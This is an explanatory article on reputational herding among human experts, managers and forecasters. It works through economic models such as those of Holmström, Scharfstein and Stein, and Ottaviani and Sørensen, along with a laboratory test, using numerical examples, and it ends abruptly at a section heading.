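# Reputational herding among experts and forecasters

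## What is reputational herding?

Reputational herding is when people who are paid for their judgement repeat what others have said to protect their reputations, even when their own evidence points elsewhere. Economists have studied it since about 1990, mostly in stock analysts, fund managers, company executives and economic forecasters, whose future pay depends on how able other people think they are. The copying misleads clients, who naturally count agreement among ten experts as ten pieces of evidence when there may be only one or two.

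Suppose an analyst covers a manufacturing company that has announced a profit target for the year. The other analysts who cover it have all published estimates of an 80% chance that it will meet the target. She has spent a week calling suppliers, who tell her that the company is cutting its orders. Tomorrow she has to publish her own estimate.

The fact she is trying to judge, whether the company will meet its target, is the *state*. The 80% that everybody shares before she speaks is the *prior*. Here it is also the *consensus*, meaning the average or most common report of the other experts. The suppliers' news is her *private signal*, evidence about the state that only she has. Suppose that evidence of this sort is right 70% of the time. If the company is going to miss the target, she hears bad news with probability 0.7, and if it is going to meet it, she hears bad news anyway with probability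 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the company meets its target, given the bad news:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Her honest number is 63%. Good news from the suppliers would have taken her to 90%.

An analyst's *ability* is how informative her private signals are. Suppose half of all analysts are able, with signals that are right 90% of the time, and the other half have signals that are right 50% of the time, so that signals are right 70% of the time on average. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which kind she is. The *evaluator* is a client deciding whether to keep paying for her research, and her *reputation* is the client's current belief that she is able, which starts at 50%. If she publishes her honest estimate of 63%, the client can work out that she heard bad news and check it against what happened at the end of the year. If the company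 misses its target, her reputation rises to 64%. If the company meets it, which she thinks is more likely, her reputation falls to 17%. Her reputation after publishing the honest estimate averages 34%, because weak analysts receive signals that contradict a well-founded consensus more often than able ones do. If she publishes 80% like everyone else, and the client infers nothing from it, her reputation stays at 50%.

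*Career concerns*, the wish to raise one's reputation because future pay or standing depends on it, therefore give her a reason to move towards 80%. If she reports 80%, the client never hears about the suppliers. A shrewd client will start to wonder how informative an 80% from her is, and much of the theory is about what happens then. This example has the same elements as the model in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), which opens with an investor who checks an analyst's report against how the investment turned out.

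### Keynes and Holmström

John Maynard Keynes described the idea in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936, before it was formally modeled. He thought that an investor who ignores the mood of the market and buys for the long term serves the public best, but draws the most criticism wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money, because his conduct is bound to look eccentric and rash to average opinion. If he succeeds, people take it as confirmation that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they show him little mercy. Keynes wrote that worldly wisdom therefore teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

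This observation about boardrooms doesn't explain how a sensible board would come to judge people that way. Bengt Holmström offered an explanation in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999), which he wrote in 1982. He was responding to the economist Eugene Fama, who had argued that managers' concern for their reputation in the labour market would often keep them working properly without a special contract. In Holmström's model, a manager's annual output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Neither the manager nor employers know how talented the manager is. Employers observe the output, subtract the effort they expect, and revise their estimate of talent to a weighted average of the old estimate and the new result, giving the new result more weight when they know little about the manager. The next year's wage is based on this estimate.

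A young manager in this position works hard even though no contract pays him for it. Employers expect the effort and allow for it when they judge his talent, so he deceives nobody, but if he slackened, they would mistake his lack of effort for a lack of talent. As his talent becomes known, he works less hard. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the model and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

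The second half of the paper matters more for herding. In it, the manager chooses investments and talent is the ability to pick good ones, so each investment also tests the manager. Suppose talented managers' projects succeed 80% of the time and other managers' projects 40%, and the market thinks a manager has a 50% chance of being talented. His reputation rises to 67% after a success and falls to 25% after a failure. Since the project has a 60% chance of success, his reputation afterward will still average 50%. The project is therefore a gamble with no expected gain for him, and if he dislikes risk he will say he found nothing worth investing in, however much money the project would make for the firm. In another example, the manager cannot prove to the firm how promising a project is, and even a manager who is indifferent to risk proposes nothing.

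Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, credit this part of Holmström's paper with the first model in which abler managers have better information about an investment and the market judges them on it. Holmström had a more mixed view of career concerns than Fama or Keynes. He concluded that they can do good or harm, depending on how closely the manager's gain in reputation matches the firm's financial gain. But the manager in his model has nobody to copy and protects himself by doing nothing. The literature on reputational herding proper begins with Scharfstein and Stein (1990), who let one manager see what another has done in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They found that managers may then mimic each other and ignore substantive private information, because a mistake harms a reputation less when others have made it too.

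### Copying without an evaluator

People also copy each other when nobody is judging them. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how rational people who choose one after another, and want only to choose correctly, can end up disregarding what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through the simplest version, which goes as follows when signals are 70% accurate.

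Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and people decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each has one private signal and can see what the earlier people did, but not what they knew. Ann goes first. Her signal is good, so she believes the project has a 70% chance of being good and adopts it. Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal is also good, his belief rises to 84%. If it is bad, the two signals cancel, his belief returns to 50%, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts. Carol now sees two adoptions. Bob may have tossed a coin, so his choice is weaker evidence than a signal, but the two choices together still justify a belief of 75%. Carol's own signal is bad, which lowers her belief to 57%, but that is still above half, so she adopts. Dan knows that Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He therefore also adopts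 whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him.

This is an *information cascade*, a point after which choices no longer depend on private signals and so reveal nothing new to observers. Carol and Dan are *statistical herding*, which means they follow earlier choices because those choices are good evidence about the state. Everyone reasons correctly, but the group still does badly. If the project is good, Ann and Bob both adopt it with probability 59.5% and both reject it with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, their choices cancel, and Carol decides as though she were first. The eventual cascade is therefore the right one about 75% of the time (59.5 out of 79). A thousand people choosing in turn are hardly more likely to be right than one person with a 70% signal, although their thousand signals combined would almost certainly show whether the project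 is good.

Such agreement is also easy to disrupt. If one public report with the same 70% accuracy pointed the other way, the shared belief would fall to 57%, and the next person's choice would again depend on their own signal.

Signals are *bounded* if a strong enough prior can outweigh any single one, as with the 70% signals here, and *unbounded* if arbitrarily strong ones can occur. With unbounded signals, someone in a line like Ann's eventually gets a signal strong enough to break a mistaken run.

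### Four things that look like it

Carol's behaviour is the most likely to be mistaken for reputational herding, and in simple cases the two produce the same choices. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that neither implies the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a project is as likely to succeed as to fail, an earlier investor evidently had a good signal, and the next person has a bad signal of equal strength. The signals cancel, so the odds remain even. If success earns 2 and failure loses 1, someone investing her own money expects to gain 0.5, so she invests despite her bad signal, which is statistical herding. A hired manager who cares only about looking able has no such reason to invest, because at even odds neither choice is more likely to prove him right. If success instead earns 1 and failure loses 2, someone investing her own money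 follows her bad signal and stays out. The manager may still follow his colleague and invest if disagreeing would make the market think less of them both.

The same applies to the stock analyst. If she had to bet her own money on whether the company would meet its target, she would bet with the crowd regardless of her reputation, because 63% is more than half. But if she publishes 80% while believing 63%, she suppresses her signal. In practice, the motives also mix. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, point out that someone who wants a reputation for good decisions has good reason to rely on what earlier decision-makers knew.

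Experts may agree simply because they have read the same thing. If all the other analysts reached 80% from one set of published accounts, they each reported honestly, without copying anyone. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding". Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive and leads many investors to sell at once. Spurious herding is efficient, whereas deliberate copying need not be, so telling them apart would be useful. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that this is always possible, since trading records seldom show why people traded.

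Sometimes people gain directly from agreeing with others. Keynes gave the best-known example in the same chapter as his remark on reputation. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses at other people's. An investor who means to sell in three months is in much the same position, because the price he gets will depend on what others will then pay. No one in this game is assessing anyone's ability. Hirshleifer and Teoh classify reputational herding with payoffs of this general kind, since a manager with a reputation to protect also gains by agreeing. However, he gains only through the evaluator's opinion of his ability, so his gain would vanish if the evaluator already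 knew that ability for certain, while the newspaper prize would remain.

The last case is what economists call partisan advice, in which the adviser wants a particular decision. An analyst whose bank is selling a company's shares would like clients to buy them, whatever she thinks they are worth. The standard model of partisan advice, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, dates from 1982. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish it from professional advice in two ways. The professional adviser wants the evaluator to think well of her and does not mind what the client buys, and the evaluator sees the outcome before judging her. If the consensus turned pessimistic, the partisan would still recommend the shares, while an analyst guarding her reputation would turn pessimistic too.

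Career concerns can also push people away from the consensus. The analyst might believe 63% but publish 40%, placing her report further from the others than her evidence warrants. This is called *anti-herding*, and the same wish to look able can produce it. For instance, Ottaviani and Sørensen note that experts may well want to differentiate their reports when only the winner collects a reward.

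## Why would a manager copy a colleague against her own evidence?

Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model has two managers, a labour market and one project. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody, including the manager herself, knows which. The first manager gets a private signal, good or bad, and decides whether to invest. The second gets her own signal and sees the first manager's choice but not her signal, then decides whether to invest in the same project. Later everyone learns whether the project was good, even if neither manager invested. The market then revises its opinion of each manager based on her choice, her colleague's choice and the outcome. The managers care only about this opinion, since they get no share of the profits.

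Smart managers receive informative signals, while dumb managers receive noise. A manager can't tell from her signal which type she is, because good and bad signals are as common among smart managers as among dumb ones. The result is driven by the assumption that signals are related across smart managers but not across dumb ones. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes this as smart managers seeing a piece of the same truth while dumb managers see unrelated noise, so two dumb managers would agree only by chance. Suppose two smart managers study the market for a new drug and both conclude that it will sell, but then an unknown rival launches a better one. Both were wrong because they were well informed about the same market, and nobody could have known about the rival.

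### A worked example

Suppose a project is as likely to succeed as to fail, and half of managers are smart. Smart managers' signals are right 80% of the time, and two smart managers always see the same signal. Dumb managers' signals are coin flips. The first manager has invested, which shows that her signal was good. The second manager has a bad signal.

The two signals are equally strong and cancel out, so the second manager thinks the project has a 50% chance of success. Investing and staying out are equally likely to prove right, so her decision depends only on how the market will judge her.

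Suppose the market expects her to be honest, that is, to invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one. To see what the market will conclude, imagine 400 pairs of managers facing a project that will succeed and another 400 facing one that will fail. Each group has 100 pairs of each combination of types. The table shows the number of pairs in which the first manager has a good signal and therefore invests.

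| Type of pair | Project succeeds, both invest | Project succeeds, second stays out | Project fails, both invest | Project fails, second stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smart | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first smart | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second smart | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Both dumb | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All pairs | 185 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| Pairs with a smart second manager | 120 (65%) | 10 (13%) | 30 (46%) | 40 (53%) |

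For instance, in 100 of the pairs, only the second manager is smart and the project fails. The first manager's signal is a coin flip, so it is good in 50 of them. The second manager's signal is correctly bad in 80% of those 50, or 40 pairs.

If both managers invest and the project fails, the market knows they are one of 65 pairs with that outcome. The second manager is smart in 30 of those pairs, so her reputation falls from 50% to 46%. If she stays out and the project succeeds, she is smart in only 10 of 75 pairs, and her reputation falls to 13%. She has made one mistake in either case, but her reputation falls much further if she makes it alone, which is the blame-sharing effect. Her reputation also rises more when she is right together with her colleague (to 65%) than when she is right alone (to 53%).

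With a bad signal and even odds, her expected reputation is therefore:

- if she imitates: 0.5 × 64.9% + 0.5 × 46.2% ≈ 56%
- if she is honest: 0.5 × 13.3% + 0.5 × 53.3% ≈ 33%

Acting on her own evidence hurts her reputation so much because two smart managers never disagree in this example. If she contradicts her colleague, the market knows that at least one of them is dumb but can't yet tell which.

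Bikhchandani and Sharma give a similar explanation for the leniency towards shared mistakes, which is that the market blames bad luck that struck two informed people at once. The degree of leniency depends on how often smart managers' signals are right. If they were right only 70% of the time, the same arithmetic would give the second manager a 53% chance of being smart after a shared failure. That is higher than where she started, because agreeing with her colleague would raise the market's estimate of her ability by more than the failure lowered it.

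### Why honesty collapses

The second manager invests despite her bad signal because investing gives her an expected reputation of 56%, compared with 33% for staying out. The market can work this out too, so it cannot keep expecting her to follow her signal. There is therefore no *separating equilibrium* for her, meaning stable behaviour in which different signals lead to different choices. Partial honesty isn't stable either. If only some managers with bad signals imitated the first manager, the expected reputation from investing would fall from 56% towards 50%, but it would stay above the 33% from staying out, so the honest ones would switch to investing.

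That leaves a *pooling equilibrium*, in which she makes the same choice whatever her signal. She invests, the market learns nothing about her, and her reputation stays at 50% however the project turns out. If she stayed out and the market inferred a bad signal, her expected reputation would fall to 33%, so she has no reason to deviate.

The first manager, by contrast, follows her signal. She has nobody to copy, and her successor's choice will reveal nothing about her. Her reputation rises to 62% if she is right and falls to 29% if she is wrong. Allowing for the chance that she is dumb, her signal is right 65% of the time, so her reputation averages 50% if she follows it and 40% if she goes against it.

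The phrase "sharing the blame" is slightly misleading, because the second manager ends up taking none of it. When both managers have invested and the project fails, the first manager's reputation falls to 29% and the second's stays at 50%, because the market knows the second would have invested anyway. The prospect of shared blame tempts her to imitate while the market still believes she is honest, but the market stops believing this because it knows she is tempted. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that the first manager is happy with the arrangement because her colleague's imitation gives her cover, but in this example it gives her little. With an honest colleague, a mistaken first manager would have a reputation of 46% if the two had agreed and 13% if they had not, and the average, weighted by how often each happens, is also 29%. Imitation removes her risk of being contradicted but leaves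 her average reputation unchanged.

The second manager gains nothing on average either. If she could commit to honesty, her reputation would end at 60% when the signals agreed, which happens 62.5% of the time, and at 33% when they didn't, which also averages 50%. Herding deprives the firm of a useful signal without making either manager look better on average.

Because neither manager cares about profit, investing is only a message to the market about what signal she had. Moreno de Barreda points out that the second manager could instead always do the opposite of the first, as long as the market expected it. Scharfstein and Stein rule out such cases by assuming that messages correspond to investments in the way that suits the firm's owners. The reputational argument alone therefore implies that the second manager's choice will be uninformative, but this further assumption is needed to conclude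 that she will copy the first.

### Does it need correlated signals?

Suppose smart managers' signals are still right 80% of the time, but each manager's signal is drawn independently given the outcome. Two smart managers can now disagree, and the first row of the table becomes 64, 16, 4 and 16. The second manager ends at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong, whatever her colleague did. At even odds she expects 45% whether she imitates or is honest, so she is indifferent and an honest equilibrium can survive. Scharfstein and Stein concluded from this that herding requires smart managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

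Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their comment of 2000 that the tie is an accident of the prior. Suppose the project has a 60% chance of success before anyone gets a signal, and keep the signals independent. After a good signal for the first manager and a bad one for the second, the odds return to 60%. The second manager now expects:

- if she imitates: 0.6 × 61.5% + 0.4 × 28.6% ≈ 48%
- if she is honest: 0.6 × 28.6% + 0.4 × 61.5% ≈ 42%

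The second manager imitates the first even though smart managers have no special tendency to agree. The first manager still follows her own signal, because a bad one would lower her estimate of the chance of success from 60% to 45%, making staying out more likely to prove right than investing. With the earlier payoffs, a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 2 for failure, the project loses the owner 0.2 on average, but the second manager invests anyway. With a prior of 40%, she instead copies a colleague who stayed out.

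In this version, the manager copies her colleague because she wants to be on the side that is more likely to win, and the colleague's choice helps show which side that is. She is not trying to share blame. The stock analyst who moved towards 80% was in the same position, but with a well-founded consensus instead of a colleague. The same pressure acts on experts who speak alone.

Scharfstein and Stein avoided this case by assuming that a signal gives a manager no information about her own ability. In the example, that is true only if the prior is exactly even. With a prior of 60%, smart managers get good signals 56% of the time and dumb managers 50%, so a bad signal is mildly bad news about the manager as well as the project. Ottaviani and Sørensen object that the assumption has no clear purpose in the model. It also cannot hold for the second manager if it holds for the first, because her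 colleague's choice has changed the odds by the time she acts. They also show that, even with the assumption, the original claim fails when there are more than two possible signals. If managers sometimes receive a third, uninformative signal, the second manager can still herd with an even prior and independent signals, provided the third signal is rare enough.

Scharfstein and Stein published a two-page reply in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. The arithmetic above is enough to show that reputational herding does not require correlation. Correlation looked necessary because of the even prior, which is a special case.

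### What correlation still adds

Correlation still strengthens the motive to copy. With an even prior, it turns a tie into a gap of 22 percentage points. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare it to adding a direct reward for agreement to a model of statistical herding. In some situations, a manager copies only because of correlation.

One of them arises when managers have some private idea of how good they are. A manager who has had encouraging feedback that the market hasn't seen has more reason to trust a signal that contradicts her colleague, and to expect that the outcome will vindicate her. With the numbers from the example, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that if signals are independent, a manager copies regardless of her own signal when she thinks she is less than 55% likely to be smart. If smart managers see the same signal, the threshold rises to 67%. A manager who puts her chances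 at 60% would therefore act on her own information in the first case and suppress it in the second.

When smart managers' signals are correlated, a manager may copy a colleague even if she has proof that the colleague is wrong. In another of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, signals are unbounded, and managers sometimes learn for certain how the project will turn out. Suppose half of managers are smart, and 30% of smart managers and 20% of dumb ones receive such proof. The first manager invests on weaker evidence, and the second then learns that the project will fail. If signals are independent, the second manager will have a reputation of 60% if she stays out and 47% if she invests, so she stays out. If two smart managers always see the same signal, she will have a reputation of 44% if she stays out and 51% if she invests. She then invests in a project that she knows will fail, because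 proving her colleague wrong would also prove that they aren't both smart. Ottaviani and Sørensen find this more likely when the first manager has a good reputation and when smart and dumb managers differ little in how often they receive proof.

They also consider managers who work on unrelated projects. One manager's choice is then no evidence about the other's project, so the other could have a reason to copy it only if their signals were correlated. They don't find this case very appealing, because it is hard to see why competent people's errors about unrelated matters should coincide.

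This part of the theory depends on smart managers' signals being more alike than dumb managers' signals. That seems natural in the drug example, but it is easy to imagine the opposite. If weak managers all take their views from the same newspaper while able ones do their own research, a manager looks worse for sharing a mistake than for making one alone. Neither model settles which case applies, and the answer will vary between professions. Correlated errors among real analysts are not enough to show blame-sharing. Ottaviani and Sørensen see it as a strength of the reputational theory that it can explain such errors without assuming that the same unpredictable events misled everyone.

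### A laboratory test

In all of these examples, the project costs the same no matter who has already invested. Share prices, however, move when people buy, and Bikhchandani and Sharma were unsure how much this would reduce the inefficiency that Scharfstein and Stein described. Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat worked out an answer in 2008. As investors buy the same asset, its price approaches its true value, and an investor can make less money by acting on her own signal. Betting against the trend and losing would still damage her reputation, and eventually that damage outweighs the profit, so she herds.

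Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, tested this prediction on 90 students at the University of Heidelberg. Three investors took turns buying one of two assets. One asset was worth 10 points and the other nothing, and each was equally likely to be the valuable one. Half of the investors were "good" and received signals that were right 90% of the time, while the others' signals were right only 50% of the time. Nobody knew her own type. Every participant wrote down what she would do as first, second and third investor, for every signal and every sequence of earlier purchases she might face. A random draw then decided which choice counted for her pay.

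In the first round, all 90 participants earned only their trading profit. In the second round, 30 of them became employers and bid for the services of the other 60. The employers saw what each of these investors had bought and which asset had won. The highest bidder paid the investor her wage and received 20 points if the investor turned out to be good.

The crucial decision falls to a third investor whose signal favours asset B after the first two have bought asset A. If those two followed their signals, A is 70% likely to win. It costs 9.3 points and is worth 7 on average, so buying it loses her 2.3 points, whereas B costs 3 and is worth 3. Without employers, she should therefore buy B. If there are employers who bid as the theory predicts, she earns a wage of 10 by buying A, because that choice reveals nothing. If she buys B, she earns 12.86 if it wins and 3.33 if it loses, or 6.19 on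 average. Buying A therefore adds 3.81 points to her expected wage, more than the 2.3 points she loses in trading, so she should herd.

Participants followed the trend in about 42% of these decisions when there were employers and about 44% when there weren't. Among the 60 people who were investors in both rounds, the share was 47.5% in the first round, without employers, and 41.7% in the second, with them. The difference was not statistically significant. Each of these people faced two mirror-image versions of the decision, which makes 120 comparisons between rounds. In 7 of them, the person followed her own signal in the first round and the trend in the second, as the theory predicts, and in 14 she did the reverse. In all other situations, participants followed their signals 86% of the time in the first round and 89% in the second.

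Roider and Voskort conclude that people imitated each other for reasons unrelated to reputation. The first round supports them, since imitation there cost money and earned nothing. They also suggest that the reputational mechanism is not at work in financial markets, but the experiment doesn't justify that claim. The predicted advantage of herding was only 1.51 points, or about 30 euro cents, and it probably didn't exist in practice. Earlier investors did not always follow their signals, so two purchases of the same asset were weaker evidence than the theory assumes. Given participants' actual behavior and the wages that winning employers offered, a third investor with a contrary signal did better by 0.4 points if she followed it. Participants were partly aware that earlier investors might not follow their signals. While 78% thought that first investors always did, only 46% thought so of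 second investors.

Another difficulty is that everyone played without employers first, and Roider and Voskort see signs that participants learned between rounds. If practice made participants less inclined to imitate, it could have hidden a small increase in imitation caused by reputation.

The employers were more lenient when an investor's mistake was shared. The winning bid for a third investor who had bought a losing asset averaged 10.1 points if both predecessors had bought it too, and 6.8 otherwise. The experiment drew each investor's signal independently, so two good investors were no more likely than chance to make the same mistake. It therefore did not include Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism, in which able people err together, although the result resembles blame-sharing. The employers had reason to be lenient only because an investor who follows a trend reveals little about herself.

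## Why does wanting to look accurate stop an expert from telling the whole truth?

An expert with no colleague to copy can still have a reason to hide what she knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed this situation in two 2006 papers, *Reputational cheap talk* and *Professional advice*. The expert receives a private signal and makes one report. Later everyone sees the true state of the world, and an evaluator compares it with her report and revises his opinion of her ability. Economists call this *reputational cheap talk* because the report affects her only through her reputation.

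It sounds like an arrangement that would keep her honest, since the evaluator will check what she says and she wants to turn out right. To see why it often doesn't, call her report m, her signal s, the state x and her ability t. She chooses the report that maximizes

V(m | s) = Σₓ P(x | s) × W(m | x), where W(m | x) = Σₜ v(t) × P(t | m, x)

W(m | x) is what report m is worth to her if the state turns out to be x. The evaluator uses the report and the outcome to work out how likely each level of ability t is, and v(t) is how much she values his believing she has ability t. V is the average of W over the possible states, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her signal affects V only through these weights, because the evaluator never sees it. Two experts who make the same report therefore end up with the same reputation in any given state, even if their signals differed. She tells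 the truth only if no other report gives her a higher average.

### Two possible signals

Suppose an expert of ability t receives a signal that is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so the signal is no better than a coin toss when t = 0 and always right when t = 1. In the opening example, the able stock analysts had t = 0.8 and the others had t = 0. Across both groups, expected ability, a, was 0.4 and signals were right 70% of the time.

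If the client believes the analyst is honest, her reputation again ends at 64% if she is right and 17% if she is wrong, whichever signal she reports, so she will report the outcome she thinks more likely. That report is honest only if her signal outweighs the prior. If her signal is right 70% of the time, a bad signal outweighs the prior when the prior probability of the good outcome is below 70%, and a good signal does so when that probability is above 30%. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, in general, honesty is stable only if the prior lies between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2.

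The analyst's prior was 80%, outside this band, so she still expected the company to meet its target after hearing the suppliers' bad news. If the client took her report at face value, she could expect a reputation of 47% if she claimed good news and 34% if she admitted the bad news, so she would claim good news. The client can foresee this and draws no conclusion from what she says. Only a pooling equilibrium remains, in which she repeats what everyone already believes and the client learns nothing.

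When the prior is inside the band, honest reporting is possible but not guaranteed. A client who expects uninformative reports will ignore them, which leaves the analyst no reason to make them informative. There is also a partly honest equilibrium. At a prior of 60%, the analyst in this equilibrium always reports good news truthfully, but reports bad news truthfully only two-thirds of the time and reports it as good the rest of the time.

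All this assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the expert says. But if a doctor advises against an experimental operation, nobody learns whether it would have worked. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an adviser whose reputation changes only if the client follows a risky recommendation and sees the result. If success would raise her reputation by 14 points and failure would lower it by 33, as in the analyst's case, she recommends the risk only when she is at least 70% sure of success, however much the client stands to gain. Like Holmström's manager, she can protect her reputation by avoiding the risk, so that there is no result to judge her by.

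### Signals of every strength

Because real evidence comes in degrees, an expert can tell small lies as well as large ones. Suppose an economist is forecasting next year's growth. Everyone expects 2%, but her own evidence points to 4%. The two are about equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take that forecast at face value will infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. When the growth figure comes out, they will judge her by how close growth was to 4%, because better economists have evidence that is closer to the truth.

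But she expects growth of about 3%, so she would prefer clients to think that her evidence had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she has to publish 2.5%. Her best forecast therefore moves only a quarter of the way from the prior to her evidence, while an honest one would move halfway. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive this amount for the case where the shared expectation and the expert's own belief both follow normal distributions. In this kind of model, any bell-shaped prior pulls her forecast toward the prior in the same way. An extreme signal is more likely to be an error than a moderate one, and the economist knows that clients will think so too.

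Full honesty is stable only if the expert never wants to shift her report, even slightly, in either direction, whatever signal she receives. With two signals this isn't very demanding, because her only possible lie is to report the opposite of what she saw, and inside the band that lie lowers her expected reputation. With a continuous range of signals, honesty has to satisfy a separate condition for each of infinitely many signals. Even if a particular prior happened to satisfy them all, a slight change in that prior would make honesty unstable. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that for almost every combination of a prior and a way of valuing reputation, full honesty is impossible if the report and the outcome together carry any information about ability. Economists call such a result "generic" because exceptions occur only by coincidence.

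### Why only the direction gets through

*Professional advice* shows that, in one natural model, the evaluator cannot learn even whether the expert's evidence was strong or weak, let alone exactly what she saw. Her evidence is a signal s between −1 and 1, whose sign shows which way the evidence points and whose size shows how strongly. For a yes-or-no question, the state x is 1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and an expert of ability t receives signal s with probability density (1 + stx)/2. This is called the multiplicative linear model because the signal, the ability and the state enter as a product. At t = 0 every signal is equally likely whatever the answer is, and as t rises, strong signals in the right direction become more common.

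Suppose half of experts have ability 1 and half have ability 0, so a = 0.5, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The table shows how an expert's reputation changes from 50%, depending on the signal the evaluator thinks she received.

| Signal the evaluator infers | Belief in "yes" that it justifies | Reputation if the answer is yes | Reputation if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
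| 0.25 | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 64% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 0% |

A bolder claim improves an expert's reputation slightly more if it is right and damages it much more if it is wrong. An expert with a signal of 0.5 can expect a reputation of 50% if the evaluator infers her signal correctly, 50.8% if he infers 0.25, and only 47.3% if he infers 0.75. She would therefore like to understate her evidence, as would every other expert who has any evidence.

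Suppose experts communicate in broad categories, saying "probably yes" for signals between 0 and 0.5 and "definitely yes" for anything stronger. The evaluator treats each phrase as the average signal behind it, 0.25 or 0.75. An expert with a signal of 0.5 expects a reputation of 50.8% if she says "probably yes" and 47.3% if she says "definitely yes", so she chooses the milder phrase, as do experts with slightly stronger signals. Raising the boundary doesn't help, because an expert at the boundary always has weaker evidence than the average expert who says "definitely yes". That phrase overstates her evidence and hurts her reputation, while the milder one understates it and helps her. Experts therefore keep switching to "probably yes" until nobody says "definitely yes".

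The same thing happens to "I can't tell". An expert who said it would keep her reputation of 50%. If her evidence were weaker than that of the average person who says "yes", she would expect a worse reputation from saying "yes". Experts near the boundary would therefore switch to "I can't tell", and the boundary would move until almost everyone was saying it. So an informative equilibrium can have only two reports, one for each side of the question. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two is also the maximum when the prior isn't even. The expert can communicate only "the direction of her information", not its intensity. With an even prior, an expert who privately believes 51% and another who believes 74% both say "yes", and the evaluator puts the probability at 62.5% in either case.

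### How easily the last two reports disappear

With two signals and expected ability a = 0.5, an expert can report honestly at any prior between 25% and 75%. In the multiplicative linear model with the same expected ability and a yes-or-no question, an informative report is possible only if the prior is between 49.3% and 50.7%.

The band is so narrow because two effects almost cancel. If the prior leans slightly towards yes, "yes" is more likely to prove right, so an expert with no evidence either way would say it. To keep the two reports equally attractive to an expert at the boundary between them, "yes" has to be reserved for stronger signals, so that a wrong "yes" does more damage to her reputation. But an expert at this higher boundary also has stronger evidence for yes, which makes "yes" more attractive to her again. Raising the boundary can therefore offset only a tiny lean in the prior.

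At a prior of 50.5%, in the equilibrium with the boundary closest to zero, experts say "yes" only if their signal is above 0.33. An expert who thinks yes is 58% likely therefore says "no", even though both her own belief and the prior favor "yes". The evaluator allows for this, and puts the chance of yes at 67% after hearing "yes" and 42% after hearing "no". By the time the prior reaches 51%, reports carry no information. A better reputation widens the range of priors at which reports are informative, but even the most admired expert cannot say anything credible on such a question if the prior is below one-third or above two-thirds.

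These numbers depend on the model, so applying them to a real profession would be a mistake. Ottaviani and Sørensen themselves give an example with three informative reports. In it, uninformed experts receive extreme signals more often than moderate ones, so moderation is a sign of ability and a middle category can survive. The economist forecasting growth is also better off than someone answering a yes-or-no question. In the normal model, where signals are unbounded, she can always credibly say whether her evidence lies above or below the shared expectation, because growth is equally likely to fall on either side of it.

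Most experts also care whether their advice does any good. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the limit of two reports still holds when the expert cares about the client's decision, provided she puts enough weight on her reputation.

### Vague but not biased

The economist's 2.5% forecast works only on clients who believe she is honest. Clients who understand her position will expect the shading and correct for it. She will then want to shade further, so no fixed amount of shading is stable. In the normal model's equilibrium, she tells clients only whether her evidence is above or below 2%. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point around 2%. Clients who hear "above" will then expect growth of about 2.6%. This is right on average across economists who say "above", but it is too low for one who privately expects 3% and too high for one who expects 2.1%.

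According to Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, forecasters shade their forecasts towards the prior if the market expects honest ones. If the market correctly anticipates what forecasters do, their forecasts are imprecise but not shaded. A systematic pull towards the consensus is therefore evidence of a reputational motive only where evaluators are somewhat credulous. Where evaluators are shrewd, the same motive makes forecasts less detailed, which is harder to detect because an outsider would need to know what the experts had seen.

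Experts who leave out detail can also appear to copy each other. If many similar experts reported without seeing each other's answers, their reports would still bunch at a few positions. Competition does not generally make experts reveal more. If their signals are independent given the true state, experts who want to look more able than their rivals report as they would alone, although they behave differently in contests with a single winner.

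An expert who values each extra point of reputation equally gains nothing on average from hiding what she knows, like the second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model. When she hides it, her client decides with less information than the expert had, and future employers learn less about which experts are able.

### When honesty survives

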